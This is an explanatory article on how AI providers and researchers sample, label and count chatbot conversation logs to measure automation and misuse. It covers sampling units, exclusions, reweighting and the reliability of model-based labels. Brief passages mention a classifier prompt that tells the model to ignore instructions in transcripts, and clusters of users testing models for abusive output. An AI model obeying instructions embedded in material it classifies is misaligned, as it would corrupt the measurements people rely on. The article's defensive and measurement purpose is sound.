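# Inferring automation and misuse from chatbot conversation logs

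## What chatbot logs contain and what is inferred from them

Companies that run AI chatbots, called providers here, store conversation logs, which record what users type, what the chatbots answer, and details such as the time and the type of account. Since 2024, several providers have used language models, the same kind of program that powers the chatbots, to sort samples of these conversations by topic and purpose, and have published the totals. Economists and journalists use the totals as evidence about which work AI is taking over. The providers' safety staff use the same technique to look for people abusing the product.

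### The main studies

In December 2024 Anthropic, the provider of the chatbot Claude, published *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), which describes a system that summarises conversations, groups similar ones and shows researchers only the groups and their sizes. Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. The company's Economic Index, a series of reports and datasets that began in 2025, uses the system to study work. The first report, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin et al., 2025), drew on more than four million conversations. It classed 43% of use as automation, where the AI carries out a task with little human involvement, and 57% as augmentation, where the person works on the task with the AI, learns from it or has it check their work.

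OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard studied 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). They found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of the total. Microsoft's *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) classified 200,000 American conversations with the Bing Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024, separating what the user wanted from what the AI did. In July 2026, Google published *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), which sorted 14.65 million interactions with the company's AI products from two weeks in April.

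Providers keep the conversations themselves private, so researchers who want to read actual text mostly use two public collections. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish what they wrote, and collected a million conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M is about as large and comes from a demonstration site for the Vicuna model and from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare models. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), it covers 25 models but includes little information beyond the text.

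The two collections look quite different from each other and from a provider's ordinary traffic. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing both, identifies many prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Tamkin and colleagues also found that LMSYS-Chat-1M had more conversations in which people were testing what a model could or would do. The public collections are still valuable, mainly because anyone can check a label against the conversation it describes.

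### What a log holds and what it lacks

In WildChat, a fairly representative example, each record holds the transcript with timestamps, the user's country and state, a scrambled ("hashed") version of the user's internet address, and the technical details that a browser sends with each request. Its million conversations average about 2.5 turns each. The hashed address lets researchers guess which conversations belong to the same person, but only roughly, since people share connections and change them. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) links 2.5 million conversations from a larger WildChat release to 1.8 million hashed addresses and advises caution about any user-level result.

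Providers have more information because most of their users sign in. Their logs tie a conversation to an account, a subscription plan and a product. They can also show which model answered, how much text it processed and whether the user clicked thumbs up or thumbs down.

Chatbot logs usually don't include the user's occupation, and it often can't be inferred from the text. As Handa and colleagues point out, a question about nutrition may come from a dietitian or from someone planning their own meals. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) compared usage data with a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Some of the gap may come from who chose to answer the survey. Anthropic's interpretation is that managers use Claude for things other than managing. This seems likely, and if so, task counts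 are a poor guide to users' occupations.

The log also records only what happens in the chat window. Handa and colleagues could not see whether users pasted the code into a program, checked the facts elsewhere or took the answer only as inspiration. They suspected that users do a good deal of editing outside the window. If so, some conversations that look like automation are really augmentation. Iscenko and colleagues state the same limit for Google's data, because a completed conversation does not show that the user reached a goal, saved time or produced anything of value.

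The third gap is intent, which matters most for misuse. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the company's public summary of the system, describes errors in both directions. Safety filters wrongly flagged job seekers who asked for advice on their own résumés, because the text contained personal information. A network of automated accounts produced spam to manipulate search engines, but no single conversation broke the rules, so only the pattern across accounts revealed it.

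These gaps are widening as products change. In the June 2026 data, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. The median session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a single human prompt, so its log may contain a lot of machine output and one sentence from the person.

### Why language models do the reading

According to United Nations University, ChatGPT handles over 2.5 billion messages a day. Reading one day's messages at ten seconds each would take about 870,000 people eight hours.

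Researchers can estimate how common a frequent use is without reading every conversation. A random sample of a thousand, which a small team could read, would measure a share near 30% to within about three percentage points. But a sample that size is too small for rare uses. If a task turns up 15 times in a million conversations, the chance of finding at least one example among a thousand is about 1.5%. Studies that aim to cover thousands of job tasks, or to find unusual abuse, therefore need far more conversations than people can read. Machine reading is also cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated a cost of $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

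Privacy is the other reason, and it would apply even to the small sample. People tell chatbots about their health, their money and their employers' business. Tamkin and colleagues add that the work is repetitive and sometimes distressing for human reviewers. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* states that the company's researchers read no user messages and relied on automated tools to categorise them.

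Because this protection prevents anyone from looking at the conversations, errors in categorizing them are hard to catch. Anthropic (2026), reporting on a pilot in which three outside research groups designed studies of Claude logs, warned that a badly phrased question can put conversations into categories that misrepresent them. The groups tested their questions on WildChat first, but some that worked well there still gave misleading categories on real Claude traffic.

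### The chain of inference

Turning chatbot logs into a published claim takes several steps. The provider samples conversations, a model labels them, software groups them or matches them to a list of tasks, and people add up the results and draw a conclusion about the world from the total. Each step relies on assumptions, which an invented conversation can illustrate. On a Tuesday afternoon, a user pastes in a clause from a service contract and asks for a rewrite that caps liability at one year's fees. The chatbot provides one, and the user asks for a shorter version, gets it and leaves.

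Handa and colleagues sampled conversations from free and individual paid plans over seven-day periods and excluded business customers. This conversation could therefore enter the data if the user has a personal account, but not if the user's employer pays for a business account. Any general statement about contract work assumes that the conversations in the sample resemble those outside it.

A program called a classifier then assigns each conversation or message to a category. In these studies it is usually a language model following written instructions. Each question it answers about every conversation is called a facet. Some facets, such as the number of messages, need no judgement. Whether the conversation was for work does need judgement, because the clause might belong to the user's employer, to a one-person business or to a dispute with a builder. The request for a shorter version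 also makes it hard to say whether the user handed the task over or collaborated on it. In Handa and colleagues' scheme, going back and forth to refine a draft is augmentation, but Anthropic's June 2026 report gives "make it more casual", said of an email, as an example of automation. Two reasonable readers could disagree about how to label the contract clause conversation, but the classifier has to choose one label.

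The study may then group the conversation with others whose summaries are similar in meaning. A model gives each group, called a cluster, a short title. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, so if the user had also asked for a restaurant recommendation, the count would have missed one of the two topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) estimates that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics.

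To make claims about jobs, studies match conversations to tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Redrafting a clause could be the work of a lawyer, a paralegal or a purchasing manager. Handa and colleagues chose the single most relevant of nearly 20,000 tasks for each conversation. Tomlinson and colleagues accepted every match among 332 broader activities, and found about three for the user's goal and six for the AI's actions in an average conversation. The first method might count the clause as one unit of legal work, while the second would divide it among drafting, editing and explaining. Both methods infer the occupation from the task, even though the user may have a different one, such as freelance photographer.

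Adding up conversations introduces thresholds. Handa and colleagues counted a task as having AI use once it appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts, so a few photographers editing their own contracts could be enough for one of a lawyer's tasks to count. In the total, a two-minute edit also counts as much as an afternoon of drafting.

The last step, from an occupation's tasks to individual workers, is the most likely to go wrong in public, because rewording one sentence is enough to introduce the error. Iscenko and colleagues found AI use in 21% of the tasks of the median occupation, among occupations with any use. A news report, Axios' *Google* (2026), described this as the average worker using AI for 21% of tasks. The study did not follow individual workers. Its figure pools many people's interactions, so an occupation could reach 21% if each user brought only one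 task, or if a few users brought many tasks each and everyone else brought none.

To claim that a chatbot took work from someone, a researcher would also need to know what the user would have done without it. The user with the contract might have paid a lawyer, rewritten the clause alone or signed it unchanged. A lawyer loses a fee only in the first case, but the log would look identical in all three. In summarising its fourth Economic Index report, Anthropic concedes that it is not always clear how conversations map onto changes in the real world.

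Some of these weaknesses affect estimates of levels more than estimates of trends. If a classifier labels the same proportion of private contracts as legal work every year, the estimated level of legal use is wrong, but a rise in it may still be real. That holds only while the method and the product stay the same, and they rarely do for long. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced its seven-day samples with continuous sampling and added a new classifier for the output of each conversation.

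### Automation and misuse

Researchers use this procedure to support two different claims. One is that AI is automating work. Handa and colleagues argue that usage data can give policymakers lead time, since patterns of use may shift before employment figures do. If they are right, governments could direct retraining or income support to the occupations that will need it, but if heavy use mostly makes workers more productive, that money would go to the wrong people. Reassuring conclusions need as much care. Iscenko and colleagues report no evidence in their data that AI is about to displace white-collar workers on a massive scale, but the conversations they classified exclude paid business use of Gemini through customers' own programs, which is where a firm replacing staff with AI would probably do it. They also say they can conclude little from their data about whether AI is reducing entry-level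 hiring.

The other claim is that a form of misuse is emerging, such as people starting to use chatbots for fraud or propaganda. Before a model's release, testers can only look for problems they have thought of, so logs are one of the few places where unforeseen abuse would show up early. Providers need that information to fix their safeguards, and legislators need it to judge whether the safeguards are adequate. Anthropic believes the public should know about misuse of its platform. In the pilot with outside researchers, it released most of the categories that described violations, but withheld or edited those that explained how users had got around its protections.

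Misuse is much harder to count than automation because it is rarer than office work and the people doing it have reason to disguise it. Anthropic also instructs the model that names its clusters to slightly prefer titles that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which helps investigators find problems but inflates any tally of them. Anthropic therefore strongly advises the outside researchers against using the clusters to measure how often a harm occurs. One of its examples is ordinary legal guidance labelled "uncredentialed legal advice", which could easily include the photographer's contract clause.

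## Choosing which conversations to count

Researchers studying usage first have to decide which conversations can enter their sample. Statisticians call the set of eligible conversations the sampling frame. A larger sample doesn't add information about anything outside the frame, so a million conversations from one product may reveal nothing about another. The researchers also have to decide what to count as one case, which can greatly change their results.

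### The unit

Suppose three people use a chatbot on the same day. Ana spends two hours on a single coding conversation and sends 28 messages. Ben asks for six recipes in six separate conversations, with one message in each. Chloe plans a trip in three conversations, with two messages in each. Together, Ben and Chloe spend half an hour and use 3,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), while Ana uses 57,000.

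| Unit | Coding | Total | Coding's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Users | 1 | 3 | 33% |
| Messages | 28 | 40 | 70% |
| Hours | 2 | 2.5 | 80% |
| Tokens | 57,000 | 60,000 | 95% |

In the table, the share of users measures how widespread coding is, and the share of tokens is close to coding's share of the provider's computing bill. Hours of work would probably be the most useful unit for claims about jobs, but chat logs don't record them.

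Most studies count conversations, which can be sampled in more than one way. Tamkin and colleagues used two methods in the same paper. For their list of the most common uses of Claude, they picked conversations at random, which gives Ana's long session the same chance of selection as any one of Ben's recipe requests. For their comparison of languages, they picked individual replies at random and then kept each conversation only once. Ana's session contains 28 replies, so it would be up to 28 times as likely to enter this sample as a recipe request. The percentages from the two samples therefore aren't directly comparable.

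OpenAI switched from sampling conversations to sampling messages between publications. *How People Use ChatGPT* drew conversations at random and then one message from each. OpenAI Signals, a dataset that the company updates regularly, draws messages directly, which gives longer conversations more weight. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, the change causes some variation in the reported shares. A chart that joins the two series might show a jump caused by the sampling change rather than by a change in how people use ChatGPT.

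A count of conversations also gives heavy users more weight than occasional ones. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that several of their million conversations may come from one person, but say that sampling by user gave similar results in earlier work. That is reassuring for the overall totals but less so for small places. In their data, Utah came a close second to Washington, DC, in Claude use per person, but a notable fraction of Utah's traffic looked like it might be coordinated abuse. The researchers' checks suggested that this traffic wasn't driving their wider findings, but it makes Utah's rank hard to trust.

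Anthropic's 2026 survey of Claude users came closer to counting people. Anthropic sampled up to 20 sessions for each respondent, so someone with 500 sessions counted no more than someone with 20. It also dropped respondents with fewer than five sessions, because so few would give a noisy picture of their habits. The results therefore describe fairly regular users.

Counting tokens gives more weight to long conversations. Anthropic found that, among work conversations, building an app takes more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation takes about a fifth as many. One app would therefore count as much as fifteen or more explanations. Conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations also used about twice as many tokens as those matched to the worst-paid third, so a token count would make AI use look more concentrated in well-paid work.

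Researchers can estimate hours from other evidence, and the estimates can differ noticeably from session counts. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), data analysis made up 33.7% of 207,049 Claude sessions in a study of scientific research, but Anthropic estimated that researchers spend 27.6% of their time on it. Because agents work for long stretches on their own, it also matters whether the hours are a person's or an agent's. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. An agent's hour may replace several hours of a person's time or none, so agents didn't necessarily do six sevenths of the work.

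### The product

People use the same model differently depending on how they reach it. Consumer chat takes place on a website or in an app. API traffic comes from customers' own programs, which send text to the model and receive its answers automatically. Coding agents such as Claude Code and office agents such as Anthropic's Cowork take an instruction and then carry out many steps.

Appel and colleagues compared chat with API traffic in August 2025. Tasks typical of computing and mathematical occupations made up 36% of chat and 44% of API use. Educational tasks were more common in chat, at about 12% compared with under 4% of API use, presumably because students use the chatbot directly instead of writing programs to call it. The difference in automation was larger still. The user or program handed the task over in 77% of API records, compared with about half of chats, so a study of chat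 alone would have missed the traffic where delegation was more common.

In API data, one record is often only part of a piece of work. Anthropic (2026), reporting on a sample from February of that year, explains that Claude Code splits a coding job into many smaller API calls, and that the classifier labels each as a separate task. A programmer's afternoon might then appear as dozens of records, while a lawyer's afternoon in the chat window appears as one conversation. An API record and a chat are therefore different units, even if a table counts each as one. The API samples also include only traffic that customers send directly to Anthropic, so they omit companies that buy access to Claude through another firm's cloud service.

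By June 2026, Anthropic was publishing one set of results for the API and another for chat and Cowork combined, and comparing both with Claude Code. OpenAI also separates its products. Its main public dataset, *Signals individual data* (2026), covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans but omits enterprise accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI warns that the data therefore probably underrepresent business and technical use, and it publishes figures for organisations on a separate page.

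### Exclusions

Providers leave out many conversations even within a product, usually for legal or privacy reasons. OpenAI's exclusions are the most fully documented. Signals omits people who say they are under 18, people who opted out of having their messages used for training, deleted conversations, and accounts that OpenAI has deactivated or banned. United Nations University notes that *How People Use ChatGPT* also omitted business and education accounts and people who weren't logged in.

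The direction of the error is fairly clear for some of these groups. A study that excludes business accounts will understate how much people use ChatGPT for work, and one that excludes minors will miss a lot of homework. People who don't log in are probably more casual users, so excluding them may make ChatGPT look slightly more work-focused than it is.

The effect of the opt-outs is harder to guess. People who handle confidential material or discuss an illness have good reason to opt out. Tamkin and colleagues also exclude customers with "zero retention" agreements, under which Anthropic doesn't keep their conversations. Organisations that negotiate such terms presumably have sensitive data, so the missing conversations may include a lot of professional work. Outsiders can't check this, because neither company says how much traffic these exclusions remove.

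Appel and colleagues also dropped conversations that seemed to come through a VPN or a hosting service, because these hide the user's location. This made their maps more accurate, but it also excluded some people who use VPNs for other reasons and some office workers whose employers route all traffic through one.

Two exclusions make these samples nearly useless for measuring misuse. Appel and colleagues drew only from conversations that Anthropic's systems had not flagged as possible violations, and OpenAI removes banned accounts from its usage data, including their past conversations. Anthropic also runs its analysis on other traffic to look for abuse, but Tamkin and colleagues explain that it restricts those results to a small number of authorised staff.

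### The time window

Until June 2026, each Economic Index report drew on about a week of conversations. A week includes both working days and a weekend, and people use chatbots differently on each. Anthropic found that personal use made up about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. If every day had equal traffic, personal use would average about 39% over a full week, and a sample from Monday to Friday would understate it by about four points.

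A one-week sample can't average out seasonal changes, however. Between the samples of November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. According to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*, coursework fell by 12 points in countries where students were on holiday in February and by 5 points where they were in class, so the holidays explain only part of the fall. Anthropic's Super Bowl advertising also brought in many first-time users, who were more likely to ask casual questions.

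Some swings are even shorter. On April 14, 2026, the day before the US tax deadline, tax conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A one-week sample that included the deadline would have overstated how often people usually ask Claude about taxes. Anthropic's newer method samples continuously and publishes monthly results, so readers can see that such a spike is temporary. Averaging over a month also reduces the spike's effect, though April's total will still be higher than May's.

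Long windows can hide change. *How People Use ChatGPT* covers more than a year, during which OpenAI changed its models and the user base grew. The share of messages unrelated to work rose so much that an average over the whole period describes neither the beginning nor the end. Chatterji and colleagues could see the rise only because they split the data by date. But splitting leaves fewer cases in each group. The first release of OpenAI's Signals used 100,000 messages a month. If a fifth of them came from the United States, an average state would have 400, and an estimate of a share near 50% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. OpenAI publishes topics by state as averages over a longer period, which makes the estimates more precise but hides any trend.

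### The main designs compared

Published accounts can differ even for a well-known sample. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, the ChatGPT study covered 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and July 2025. The HBS AI Institute also gives about 1.1 million conversations, but says the period ended in June. OpenAI's announcement gives 1.5 million conversations, which may be the message count mislabeled as conversations.

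The 200,000 Copilot conversations form two samples. Tomlinson and colleagues drew one sample of 100,000 uniformly from American conversations and based most of their results on it. The other 100,000 conversations each contain at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings helped the researchers judge which activities went well, but users who leave ratings may not be typical, so this sample is a poor measure of how common an activity is.

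| Study | Sample | Product | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | 1 million conversations | Claude.ai, Free and Pro | 17–24 October 2024 |
| Handa and colleagues | Over 4 million conversations | Claude.ai, Free and Pro | Weeks in December 2024 and January 2025 |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | 100,000 conversations, plus 100,000 with ratings | Bing Copilot, US only | January–September 2024 |
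| Chatterji and colleagues | About 1.1 million conversations | ChatGPT, consumer plans | May 2024–July 2025 |
| Appel and colleagues | 1 million conversations, plus API records | Claude.ai, Free and Pro; API | 4–11 August 2025 for Claude.ai |
| Anthropic, February sample | 1 million conversations | Claude.ai and API | 5–12 February 2026 |
| Iscenko and colleagues | 14.65 million interactions | Google's AI products | Two weeks in April 2026 |
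| Anthropic, June report | Continuous daily sample | Chat and Cowork, Claude Code, API | Spring 2026, monthly results |
| OpenAI, Signals | 100,000 messages a month in the first release | ChatGPT, individual plans | July 2024–September 2026 |

No two rows match on unit, product and period, so a difference between two studies' results could come from any of these, or from how their classifiers work.

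### Differences between providers

Some differences are too large to result from study design alone. In February 2026, computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations. On ChatGPT, Chatterji and colleagues found that programming was a relatively small share of use, and OpenAI has called it a niche activity. Practical guidance, writing and information-seeking made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations, which left about a fifth for programming, images, self-expression and everything else. The categories aren't identical, since "computing and mathematical" also includes work such as fixing a network. Still, anyone who treated Claude's figures as representative of AI use in general would greatly overestimate the share that is software development.

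Copilot is closer to ChatGPT in this respect. Tomlinson and colleagues found considerably less computing and mathematical work on Copilot than Handa and colleagues found on Claude, and they argue for combining studies of several platforms. Appel and colleagues suggest some reasons why coding makes up so much of Claude's use: the model is good at it, developers adopt new tools quickly, and they can often do so without asking permission.

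Usage also varies by country. Coding accounts for over half of Claude use in India and about a third worldwide. Part of the gap between Copilot and Claude may therefore come from the Copilot sample being entirely American, while Americans account for only 21.6% of Claude use.

The public collections have other biases. Tamkin and colleagues ran their system on WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and found that coding made up 15–25% of conversations, which is not unusual. But Midjourney prompts made up most of one of WildChat's largest categories. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, one large cluster was titled "Generate extreme sexual, hateful, and abusive content", probably the work of visitors testing the models. Treating LMSYS-Chat-1M as a sample of ordinary users would make abuse seem far more common than it is. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes public datasets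 as skewed towards casual use. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its own data as the better source, but the WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M results are consistent with that description.

### When the mix changes

The overall automation rate can change when the mix of products in the sample changes, even if the rate for each product stays the same. Suppose a classifier labels 45% of a provider's chats and 75% of its API records as automation in each of two years. If API records make up 20% of the sample in the first year, the overall rate is 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 75 = 51%. If they make up 40% in the second year, the overall rate is 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 75 = 57%.

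Automation has risen by six points, even though chat users and API customers each behave exactly as before. The rise reflects a real change, since more of the AI's activity now takes place inside automated programs. But it isn't evidence that people have become more willing to hand over their work, or that the model has become better at doing it alone.

The total can even move in the opposite direction from both of its parts. If automation falls to 40% in chat and 70% in the API while the API's share doubles as before, the total is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 70 = 52%, one point higher than in the first year. These conditions are realistic. Anthropic's February 2026 study reported that augmentation had increased in both Claude.ai and the API since November, while coding was moving from Claude.ai to the API. The study presented the two products separately, so readers could see the change in each, whereas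 a single combined figure might have suggested that augmentation had fallen.

The same thing happens within a product. According to PPC Land, the average value of a Claude.ai task, measured by the hourly wage of the Americans who normally do it, fell from $49.30 in January 2025 to $47.90 in February 2026. Anthropic attributes most of this to a growing number of simple factual questions, such as sports results, and to coding work moving to the API. The lower average on Claude.ai is therefore not evidence that programmers were doing less valuable work with AI.

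### Reweighting

Researchers can separate a change in behaviour from a change in product mix by holding the mix constant. In the example above, they would apply the first year's proportions, 80% chat and 20% API, to both years. The automation rate would then be 51% in each year, and the apparent rise would disappear. In the second version, where automation fell in both products, the fixed-mix rate would drop from 51% to 46%.

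Reweighting can also correct a sample that has the wrong proportions. Each case gets a weight equal to its group's true share divided by the group's share of the sample. If Mondays account for 15% of a month's messages but only 12% of the sample, each Monday message counts as 1.25 messages. OpenAI does this in Signals because the logging system it draws from has captured different proportions of traffic on different days. Its weights never exceed 1.5, so the correction is small.

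Appel and colleagues used a more elaborate version to compare countries. Some countries might have more automation because their users do more coding, so the researchers calculated the automation rate each country's task mix would predict. Suppose that worldwide, 60% of coding conversations and 40% of tutoring conversations are automation. A country that divides its use equally between the two should have a rate of 50%. If its actual rate is 58%, the task mix doesn't account for the other eight points. After a similar adjustment to usage per head, countries that used Claude more still had less automation. Task mix therefore didn't fully explain the pattern, and the researchers could only speculate about what else did.

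It is sometimes possible to measure how much of a difference between products comes from what people use them for. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a five-point scale, and found that Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork conversations. About a third of the gap came from differences in what people made with each product, and the rest came from people delegating more in Claude Code when they made the same things.

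Reweighting requires knowing the true proportions. Providers know how much traffic each of their products carries, but they rarely publish it, so outsiders usually can't reweight the figures across products. Large weights also make results less precise. If a group makes up 20% of all users but only 1% of a sample of 1,000, its ten members each need a weight of 20. By the usual formula, the reweighted sample is only about as precise as a simple random sample of 215, because those ten people carry a fifth of the total weight.

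Weights also don't help if the people in the sample differ from the missing ones in ways that the groups don't capture. Doubling the weight of lawyers on personal plans won't reproduce what lawyers do on their firms' accounts, where they may upload whole case files. A group that is entirely absent can't be weighted at all. The consumer studies leave out enterprise customers, and every provider's data leaves out people who instead use a rival's chatbot, an open-weight model that anyone can download, or a model that a company runs on its own machines.

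The resulting uncertainty can be large. Suppose one provider handles 30% of all AI use and finds that half of that share is automation. If the provider knows nothing about the other 70%, the rate for AI use as a whole could be anywhere from 15% to 85%. A larger sample from the same provider can't narrow that range, but surveys can, by asking people which systems they use and for what.

Users can also switch to models whose conversations the provider can't see. People who want a chatbot for fraud may switch to a model without safeguards, and ordinary businesses switch to save money. If a company replaces Claude with its own model for answering customers' emails, Anthropic's logs will show less automation of customer service, even though the company is automating as much of it as before.

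## Labelling conversations with a language model

Once researchers have a sample, they need to label each conversation or message in it. They write a prompt with a question, the permitted answers and usually a few examples. A program adds the transcript, sends everything to a language model and records the reply. The researchers then count the replies to calculate the percentages they publish.

OpenAI has published the prompts for most of its labels. To label whether a message was for work, the company gives the model the message and some of the conversation before it, and asks for a 1 if the message is likely part of work or a 0 if not. The prompt's two examples are rewriting an HR complaint (1) and asking whether ice reduces pimples (0). The prompt also tells the model not to follow any instructions in the transcript. Without that rule, a model given a request for a poem might write the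 poem instead of labelling the request.

Researchers used to label thousands of texts by hand to train a classifier for each new question. A prompted model needs no such training, and *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023) helped popularise the method. On 6,183 tweets and news articles, ChatGPT gave the same label across repeated runs 91% of the time, or 97% with a setting that makes its output less random. Trained human annotators agreed with each other 79% of the time. A model can still be consistently wrong, for example if it always labels freelance work as a hobby. *Testing the Reliability of ChatGPT for Text Annotation and Classification* (2023) warned within weeks that researchers might stop checking the model's labels against human ones.

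### Closed and open questions

A closed question has a fixed set of answers, such as "work" and "not work", or a list of 24 topics. An open question, such as "what task is the user working on?", lets the model reply in its own words, and software then groups similar replies.

Closed questions are better for measuring how common something is. A person can answer the same question about the same conversation, so researchers can calculate how often the model is wrong. The categories also stay the same from month to month, while groups made from open answers change. Anthropic notes that two runs of its system on the same data will produce different groups. The company therefore recommends closed questions for counting and open ones for finding out what each category contains.

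A fixed list of categories can miss topics its designers didn't think of. *Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) uses 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 people who were paid to share their histories. It sorts the conversations into OpenAI's 24 topics and separately groups them by similarity, using software that needs no list. Grouping by similarity produced clusters of religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan, and of questions about earning money online in India, Pakistan and Brazil. OpenAI's list has no category for either, and its prompt puts "Is turkey bacon halal?" under cooking and recipes.

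Category names can also mislead. OpenAI combines the 24 topics into seven groups for publication. The prompt puts slides for a tax law conference and a spreadsheet of mortgage payments in the Multimedia group, which most readers would expect to contain only images and video. Anyone using the Writing group to estimate how much office paperwork ChatGPT produces would miss the slides and the spreadsheet.

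### OpenAI's five classifiers

Chatterji and colleagues used five classifiers, all prompted models, for *How People Use ChatGPT*. One decides whether a message is for work. Another decides whether the user is asking for information or advice, asking the model to do something, or expressing something without requesting either. The other three assign the message one of the 24 topics, match it to one of 332 work activities in O\*NET, and rate the quality of the interaction by how satisfied the user seems.

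The researchers had the model label one message at a time, with up to ten earlier messages as context. The context was included because a single message, such as "shorter, please", often makes no sense alone. Some people use one long conversation for everything, so a label for the whole conversation would mean little. The researchers didn't give the model the user's occupation or education, although these would probably have made its work-related labels more accurate.

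The work label produced the study's best-known result, that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% about a year later. Work messages also grew over the year, 3.4-fold, but other messages grew eightfold. More than two thirds of the growth in non-work messages came from changes within groups of people who had signed up at the same time, so the arrival of more casual users explains less than a third of it.

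OpenAI's question is about employment, so "non-work" presumably includes coursework, such as a student's essay. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a question from the Anthropic Economic Index that separates work, coursework and personal use, and found that 20.8% of their conversations were work and 19.6% were coursework. With OpenAI's yes-or-no question, about 79% of the same conversations would have been non-work, and a quarter of those would have been coursework. The study's participants were young and many were students, so coursework probably makes up a smaller share of non-work conversations among ChatGPT users in general.

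### Checking the labels

The OpenAI researchers couldn't read users' messages, so they tested the model's labelling on WildChat instead. Several people labelled 149 examples from it, and the researchers compared these labels with each other and with the model's.

Studies usually report such comparisons as kappa (κ), which measures agreement beyond chance. It is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. Suppose two people each label 27% of messages as work. If they labelled at random, they would still agree on 60.6% of messages, because most messages would get "not work" from both. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is (0.90 − 0.606) / (1 − 0.606), or about 0.75.

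A critique on the blog Thoughtful Technologist, *What the Methodology Really Tells Us*, points out that OpenAI's human annotators often disagreed. Their κ was 0.46 for topic and only 0.13 for interaction quality. Other studies have found a similar range of agreement. In *When Less Is More* (2026), three people sorted 1,000 queries from an AI platform into clearly work-related, weakly work-related and personal. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people judged whether each of 100 messages was collaborative or simply gave the AI an order. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, researchers labelled 300 WildChat conversations by whether the chatbot had completed the task.

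| Label | Study | κ between human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to work | *When Less Is More* | 0.87 |
| Collaborative or directive | *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* | 0.51 |
| Topic | Chatterji and colleagues | 0.46 |
| Task completion | *Adopt ≠ Adapt* | 0.25 |
| Interaction quality | Chatterji and colleagues | 0.13 |

People agree fairly well about what a message is for but poorly about how well the conversation went. Agreement between models and people follows the same pattern. In *When Less Is More*, κ between the model and the human majority was 0.815, though the model and the human labellers both had information about the user's job, which OpenAI's classifier lacks. For the collaborative-or-directive label, κ between model and humans was only 0.20 to 0.40, depending on the task.

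When people can't agree on a label, it isn't clear what the model is measuring. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* compared the researchers' own answers with the model's and concluded that the model's "completed" label mostly reflected whether the task was concrete enough to be completed at all. A conversation that consists only of "Hi", for example, is not concrete enough. Completion rates based on this label might therefore rise because people made more specific requests, even if the chatbot was no better at handling them.

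In the same study, the agreement figures depended heavily on the test sample. The researchers had picked equal numbers of conversations that the model labelled completed, partly completed and not completed. One researcher agreed with the model on 52% of these conversations and the other on 39%. The labels are very uneven in WildChat as a whole, and after weighting for this, the researchers estimated agreement of 72% and 81%. A reader who sees only the weighted figures might think the label much more reliable than it is for the less common outcomes.

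OpenAI's test also had few examples. If 27% of the 149 messages were about work, that is about 40 messages. If the model had labelled 36 of those 40 correctly, its true success rate on work messages could plausibly be between 77% and 96%.

### Wording and context

Small differences in the wording of the user's message or the researchers' question can change the label. OpenAI's prompt gives "Rewrite this email to make it more formal" as an example of doing. When the Thoughtful Technologist blogger tried a politer version, which asked the model to "tell me" how the email should look more professional, the classifier labelled it as asking. The topic prompt's examples include similar borderline cases. A question about what to do for a tenth anniversary goes under relationships, while a request for anniversary gift ideas goes under creative ideas. After OpenAI combines the topics, the first counts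 as Self-expression and the second as Practical Guidance.

The definition of a category matters even more. OpenAI defines "expressing" as whatever is neither asking nor doing, which would include "ok". Roy Chowdhury and Garimella redefined it as sharing emotions, statements or reflections, and added an "other" category for the rest. This change raised the share of conversations labelled expressing from a few percent to about a fifth in each of the four countries. One of the researchers then read 400 of these conversations and found that nearly all also contained a request. For example, one person described symptoms and then asked what a newly prescribed medicine does. The researchers concluded that expressing can't be separated from requesting, because the request is about what the person has disclosed. It would therefore be wrong to infer that a fifth of ChatGPT use is emotional conversation.

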